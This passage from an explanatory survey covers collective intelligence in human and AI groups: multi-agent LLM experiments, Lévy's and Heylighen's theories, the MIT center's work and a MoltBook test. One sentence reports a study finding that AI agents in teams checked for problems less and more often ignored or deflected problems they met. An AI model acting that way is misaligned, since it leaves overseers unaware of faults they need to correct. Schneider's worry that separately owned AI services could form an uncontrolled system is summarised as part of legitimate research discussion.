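On the hidden profiles, agents that debated did much worse than agents that simply passed on their private facts, because the debaters sent each other conclusions. An agent that had seen only part of the evidence would argue for the wrong option, and the agents that read its argument would adopt that view instead of asking for the facts they lacked. Passing on the facts also used fewer tokens.

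The science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult graduate-level multiple-choice test, and every agent saw the whole question. Neither debate nor the message board reliably beat a single agent, let alone a vote. In tests with a smaller model on six sets of tasks where all agents had the same information, three existing ways of organising AI groups never beat a majority vote given the same resources. When copies of a model have read the same question, their messages mostly repeat information the recipient already has.

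The group scored 95.9% against a pass@n of 64.9%, but the experimenters had created the difficulty by withholding facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget reached 94.2%, so splitting the material among four agents gains almost nothing when one can read everything. The document collection is better evidence for groups, because no agent could read all of it. Three agents each read a share of the documents, and a fourth combined their findings. When the agents instead organised themselves, they opened many of the same documents and reached only 20.0%.

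### Agents that organise themselves

He and colleagues also tested whether identical agents would find a good organisation without help. Each agent had the right to read one message and could transfer that right to another agent. If several agents transferred theirs to the same one, it could read all the facts and act as a hub. Qwen3.8-27B agents formed a hub in about a third of the runs, and allowing transfers raised their accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%. Of the other five models, four never formed hubs and one did so in under 5% of runs. Spontaneous organisation therefore depended on the model and was not a general behaviour of groups of agents.

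The agents also used about two thirds of their tokens negotiating and waiting, and a group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents would have. When the same model wrote instructions for its group beforehand, based only on the rules of the game, it described the same kind of hub. Groups that followed these instructions reached 87.9% with less than half as many tokens. The model could evidently organise the work in advance, and most of the waste came from the agents working this out again during each task.

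A team can also need to assign responsibility explicitly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that agents working in teams checked for problems less than single agents did, and more often ignored or deflected those they encountered. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, but having the agents criticise each other did not reliably help.

### Does discussion itself help?

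El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for discussion in *Physics of Agents*. In most of their experiments, 32 agents answered a two-option mathematics question and then exchanged messages for eight rounds. Each agent had seen a worked solution to a different mathematics problem, which gave the group some variety of expertise. The share of groups with a correct majority tended to rise over the rounds, and for all four models tested, wrong majorities became right more often than right ones became wrong.

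This design does not separate the effects of discussion from those of extra computation. It compares a group's first answers with its answers eight rounds later, after every agent has considered the question nine times. A fair test would also let 32 agents reconsider the question eight times without seeing each other's messages. El and colleagues say their groups probably benefit from additional computation.

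There is some evidence that the messages mattered. In a statistical model of how agents changed their minds, friendly neighbours with the correct answer had more influence than friendly neighbours with the wrong one, which would make sense if sound arguments are more persuasive. But an agent that would have corrected itself anyway could look as though its correct neighbours had convinced it. Discussion also moved opinions on political questions that have no agreed answer, so a group that changes its mind is not necessarily getting closer to the truth. With three of the four models, discussion tended to move these political opinions to the right.

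### A c factor for groups of agents

In *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask Woolley's question about AI, which is whether groups of agents have a general ability of their own. Bates and Gupta's objection about human groups also applies to this kind of test. If some groups run a strong model and others a weak one, the groups with the strong model will do better on nearly everything, and a general factor will appear even if the agents never exchange a useful message. To learn about collaboration, researchers have to compare groups that use the same model but work in different ways.

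Most of the human predictors of c cannot vary among such groups. Copies of one model all have the same ability, and the proportion of women has no counterpart. Social sensitivity has a counterpart, but it would differ between models and not between copies. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found a c factor in groups of people who communicated only by text, and scores on the eyes test also predicted it in those groups. So the useful skill can't just be reading faces, and may include working out what other members know or think. Li and colleagues found that weak models were poor at this. These models agreed quickly and moved on, while the best ones remarked that a fact was new to them and asked for more.

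Turn-taking applies most directly to AI agents, because a developer can set who speaks and when. But equal turns may be the wrong goal for them, since the hub groups did better when one agent did nearly all the reading. Among people, equal turns may help mainly by letting everyone share what only they know, and agents can pass on those facts without taking equal turns.

Researchers can also use copies to study collaboration while holding individual ability fixed, which is very hard to do with people. He and colleagues trained agents on messages from their own group discussions, keeping only messages that passed an automatic check, such as whether an agent had reported all its private facts. In one experiment, the trained agents were no more accurate alone than before, but their groups did better. At least for these agents, training could improve collaboration separately from individual ability.

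## Theories and case studies of large networks

Researchers can give a small group a task and score the result, but they can't do that with the whole internet, where millions of people choose their own tasks and mostly never meet. Early work on collective intelligence at this scale was therefore theory about what a worldwide network could become. Case studies of particular websites came later, followed by scored tests.

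### Lévy's ideal

The French philosopher Pierre Lévy published *Collective Intelligence* in 1994, and an English translation followed in 1997. In *Are social networks and AI responsible for our misfortunes?* (2025), Lévy recalls that less than 1% of humanity was online when he wrote the book. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Collective Intelligence Versus the Expert Paradigm* quote his definition of collective intelligence as "a form of universally distributed intelligence, constantly enhanced, coordinated in real time", which puts people's skills to effective use.

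Lévy used "universally distributed" to mean that no one knows everything and everyone knows something. He complained that school reports, job profiles and unemployment hide much of what people can do, and called this a terrifying waste. He thought communication technology should help people discover each other's skills and combine them.

For Lévy, the purpose of collective intelligence is the "mutual recognition and enrichment of individuals", not merging people into a higher mind. According to the reading notes in van Steenbergen's *Collective Intelligence* (2000), Lévy's book calls an ant colony the opposite of collective intelligence, because the colony behaves intelligently while each ant is stupid and does not know what the colony is doing. A community could therefore meet Lévy's standard without outperforming anyone, and a copy clan could fail to meet it even if it solved every problem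 it was given.

Lévy now describes his vision as an ideal to guide action and says he never predicted that the internet would bring it about by itself. His main examples of progress towards it are Wikipedia and free software such as Linux. The media scholar Henry Jenkins studied a more modest example, the fans of the television show *Survivor* who pooled clues online to work out the results before broadcast. According to the MIT slides on his study, the fans still had experts and hierarchy, and some formed closed "brain trusts", which protected privacy and made their information more accurate. The slides also say that the fans did best when they doubted and contested every claim. Open sharing alone does not seem to have been enough even for this fairly simple task.

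In *Learning in collective intelligence with artificial intelligence* (2026), Lévy treats language models as a product of collective intelligence. He describes them as statistical compressions of the digital records people have built up, and as an interface between those records and living people. This is a fair description of where a model's knowledge comes from, but it leaves open how much a group of such models could do without people.

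### The Global Brain

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has a more ambitious theory of a Global Brain, which he defines as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all people and machines as they interact over the internet. He compares it to a nervous system for society. Forerunners of the idea include the "world brain" that H. G. Wells proposed in the 1930s and the theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth. The writer Peter Russell popularised the term "global brain" in the 1980s. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read was clear about how such a network would learn, think or solve problems.

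Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, tried to fill that gap. Pages joined by links already resembled a memory, but only authors could add links, and no author could survey millions of pages. Heylighen and Bollen borrowed a principle from neuroscience called Hebb's rule, by which connections between things that are active together grow stronger. Every link gets a numerical strength, and software changes it as people browse:

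- **Frequency.** When a user goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity.** When a user goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5, even if no such link was visible before.
- **Symmetry.** When a user goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

Suppose someone goes from "cat" to "dog" to "garden". The links from "cat" to "dog" and from "dog" to "garden" each gain 1 in strength, the two reverse links gain 0.3, and a possible shortcut from "cat" to "garden" gains 0.5. Each page displays only its strongest links. If enough people take the same route, the shortcut appears on the "cat" page, and later users decide by their clicks whether it stays.

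### An experiment with 150 nouns

In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) tested these rules on volunteers from the internet. They took 150 common English nouns and gave the links between them small random strengths. A volunteer saw one noun above a list of the ten most strongly linked to it, chose the closest association, and moved on to that noun's page. The experiment ran twice in 1995, each time with over 600 people, who made about ten choices on average. Only the second run used the symmetry rule.

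The lists soon began to make sense. At the start, "mind" led to "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After visitors had made 4,200 choices in total, an average of only 28 per noun, the top four links from "mind" were "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view". The nouns also formed recognisable clusters, such as one for time that contained "century", "day" and "evening". The clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76%, although the runs began with different random links and had different visitors. At least six of the 20 strongest links at the end of the second run had gained strength from transitivity or symmetry before visitors first chose them directly.

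Popularity distorted the results. Nearly all paths in the first run ended in one cluster of heavily linked nouns, so other nouns got few visits and their lists stayed poor. The symmetry rule eased this by creating links that led back out of the cluster. Visitors also chose mostly from the first ten words they saw, which depended on earlier visitors' choices. Similarly, the students in Zurich who saw each other's estimates no longer gave independent answers.

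Bollen and Heylighen considered the criticism that such a system would promote conventional associations and bury original ones. They replied that an author's own links would stay in place, and that a link would compete only with others on the same page, so specialists would shape the links on specialist pages. This reply works for a page on a rare disease but less well for a controversial page that many non-specialists read.

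The experiment shows that simple rules can extract shared knowledge from people's behaviour without anyone organising it. But nearly every visitor already knew that "mind" goes with "thought". Bollen and Heylighen did not test whether the finished network helped people find anything faster or could solve problems that its users could not.

### From memory to thought

Heylighen and Bollen's proposal for problem-solving was spreading activation. Software gives the words in a query some activation, which then flows along the links. A newly reached node *j* receives

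a_j = Σ w_ij × a_i, summed over every active node *i* that links to it,

where a_i is the activation of node *i* and w_ij is the strength of the link.

Their example is a dog owner who wants to know why the dog keeps licking a mirror. A keyword search fails if nobody has written about that exact habit. But in a well-linked network, "dog" leads to "animal", "licking" to "touching" and "mirror" to "glass". If the three query words start at 1 and every link has strength 0.5, an article about animals that like to touch glass, linked from all three broader words, receives 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An article linked only from "animal" receives 0.25, so the owner would see it lower in the results.

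At a later stage, software would look for gaps and contradictions in the stored knowledge and send questions to the people most likely to resolve them. Users' brains would then be nodes in the network. The experiment with nouns did not test any of this. Even in theory, spreading activation mostly finds answers that somebody has already written down, and the proposal for discovering new rules was much vaguer.

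### Would superintelligence be distributed?

Heylighen (2012) later argued in *A brain in a vat cannot break out* that superintelligence has to take this form, emerging from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed an AI that becomes superhuman by repeatedly improving itself. Heylighen's premise was that intelligence depends on rich, constant interaction with the outside world, which a sealed-off program lacks. Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, likewise expected superintelligence to be spread across all people and artifacts.

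Heylighen's premise may be right, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI system can interact with the world without being a network that includes everyone. Today's AI agents search the web, run programs and see the results, and their models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, yet a single company can own such an agent. His argument is a better objection to an AI that improves itself in isolation than to AI systems in general.

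Critics have attacked the comparison with a brain too. *The Internet and the brain*, an article on the website Explain that Stuff, reports that the AI researcher Mark Humphrys dismissed Russell's version as "vague and unconvincing analogies". Heylighen and Bollen's learning rules partly answer this criticism, because they specify exactly how a link changes and anyone can test them.

It is harder to say how intelligent the network is. Heylighen's *The Global Brain* describes a simulation in which agents pass problems and opportunities to one another, and a link grows stronger whenever an agent benefits from what arrives through it. This could show that a network improves by the simulation's own measure of benefit, but it doesn't score the real internet or compare what people can do with and without it. Without such a score or comparison, it is difficult to know what evidence would count against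 Heylighen's forecast that the Global Brain will approach omniscience and omnipotence within a few decades.

A third worry is that individuals would become subordinate to the whole. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, acknowledges this risk and offers a model in which control is distributed, as in a market. Heylighen and Bollen had earlier argued that people lose little by sharing knowledge, since a fact is no less useful to its owner when others have it. But they also suggested that people might be allowed to use the network only if they contributed to it, and someone who depended on it could hardly refuse to contribute. They conceded that merging everyone's goals is much harder than merging knowledge, and made no prediction about it.

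In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider revives the hypothesis for an internet full of language models. She argues that people become nodes when they exchange information with a worldwide AI system, even through a phone. She thinks such a system will probably exist within five to ten years, but it is hard to tell whether one exists already because its abilities may be hidden. Her main concern is control, because separately owned AI services could combine into a system that no company designed, and making each service safe might not make the combination safe.

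In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses networks as one of several possible paths to superintelligence. He thinks better networks and organisations might eventually produce weak forms of superintelligence, but will more probably help people solve problems, including the problem of building AI. He also says that failings such as status games and concealed information hold collectives back.

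Bostrom also considers whether the internet might "wake up". It is implausible that intelligence would appear by accident when engineers find it so hard to build on purpose. In his more plausible version, many people spend years improving search, data formats and software agents, until one last ingredient turns the network into a unified intelligence. He notes that this path then merges with the ordinary development of AI. That seems right, and it means the Global Brain is hardly a separate forecast, because the decisive part would be the AI.

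### The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence

The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, which opened in 2006, began with a practical question: how can people and computers be connected so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer ever has? Thomas Malone, Robert Laubacher and Chrysanthos Dellarocas approached it through cases. In *Harnessing Crowds* (2009), they collected nearly 250 examples of collective intelligence on the web and broke each into tasks, asking four questions about every task:

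| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| What is the task? | Create something, or decide something |
| Who does it? | A crowd that anyone can join, or people chosen by a hierarchy |
| Why do they do it? | Money, love (including enjoyment) or glory |
| How do they do it? | Create separately or together; decide as a group or individually |

Most systems combine several answers. At Threadless, a T-shirt company, anyone could submit a design and users scored the entries, but staff chose which ones to print. Linux also has a crowd of contributors, but Linus Torvalds and his deputies decide what to accept. The classification includes advice on when each arrangement fits. People can create separately if the work splits into independent pieces, as it does when they upload videos, but they have to collaborate if the pieces depend on each other, as in a Wikipedia article.

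This is more useful to someone building a system than the comparison with a brain. But a collection of well-known websites includes few of the many that failed. Without the failures for comparison, nobody can tell which features made the successful ones work.

Fifteen years later, a team from the center tested a version of its founding question. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64.

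Adding the AI improved results by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but adding people worsened them by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. People who are worse than the AI at a task are probably also bad at recognising when to overrule it. Combining people and AI led to losses on decision tasks and a gain of 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, but that gain was not statistically significant, and only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative tasks.

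These results are now mostly of historical interest. The experiments largely predate capable language models, and in most of them a program advised a person, with no real division of work. As AI improves, more tasks fall into the group where adding a person made performance worse. But the combinations usually failed to beat even the better of the two partners, which is a far lower standard than the one in the founding question.

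### Two million agents on MoltBook

MoltBook, a social platform where AI agents post and comment, makes it possible to test a large group with no people in it. It hosts over two million agents. The *Superminds Test* used accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents to post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It counted a question as solved jointly if the comments, taken together, reached the right answer. The agents solved three questions (0.14%). Answering alone with extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%.

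The agents scored so low mainly because 98.4% of the posts drew no comment. On the 35 posts that drew comments, the agents solved three questions through discussion (8.6%), while the two models solved five (14.3%) and seven (20.0%). These are too few to establish much. At least one comment contained the right answer on four of the 35, so discussion added nothing to what individual commenters had offered. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

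Two easier tests help to explain the result by showing that the agents rarely tried to combine facts, though they often succeeded when they did. The researchers posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three got no reply, but 11 of the 12 attempted solutions were correct. The researchers also started 50 counting games, in which an agent only had to reply with the next number. Thirty-five got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies to the others were valid.

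MoltBook is therefore weak evidence about AI collectives in general. Its agents were neither assigned to solve the questions nor rewarded for doing so, and a human social network would probably also ignore most exam questions from a stranger. In the MIT center's terms, the platform had a crowd but gave it no reason to do this work and no method for combining the results. A fair test of a group also requires equal budgets, but a question without comments received almost no computation. However, conversations across the rest of the platform were also shallow and rarely went beyond one round of replies, so the silence was not limited to the researchers' posts.

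### The case for social superintelligence

In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas expect the next large advance in AI to come from better-organised societies of agents. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social, as when language and later writing let people build on each other's knowledge. They expect the next leap to resemble a growing city of people and specialised agents more than a single giant mind. Such a society would need institutions, with roles and rules that let some agents check others. MoltBook has almost none of these, so it is not a counterexample to their view.

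They also point to models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning often resembles a debate between several points of view. This suggests that disagreement helps with hard problems, but the whole debate takes place inside one model. If one model can produce opposing views by itself, a developer has less reason to pay for many separate agents. The case for a society of agents is stronger when its members have different information, for example because no single agent can read all the documents.

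The economist Glen Weyl goes further and argues that superintelligence already exists and is social, according to *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, from Columbia's Data Science Institute. He uses the word more loosely than Bostrom does, since today's societies cannot vastly outperform themselves, but his practical argument doesn't depend on the label. *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), in the Harvard Gazette, reports that he thinks digital systems cut off from people become dangerous because they lack corrective feedback, and less useful because they play no part in production.

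Weyl's favourite example is a Taiwanese platform that groups users by viewpoint and promotes posts that win agreement across the groups. Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts, works similarly. Bollen and Heylighen's rules would have counted a thousand clicks from like-minded users as a thousand votes. Agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence, because they are less likely to share an error. Developers could try the same rule on AI agents, but they would first have to find models that disagree often enough.
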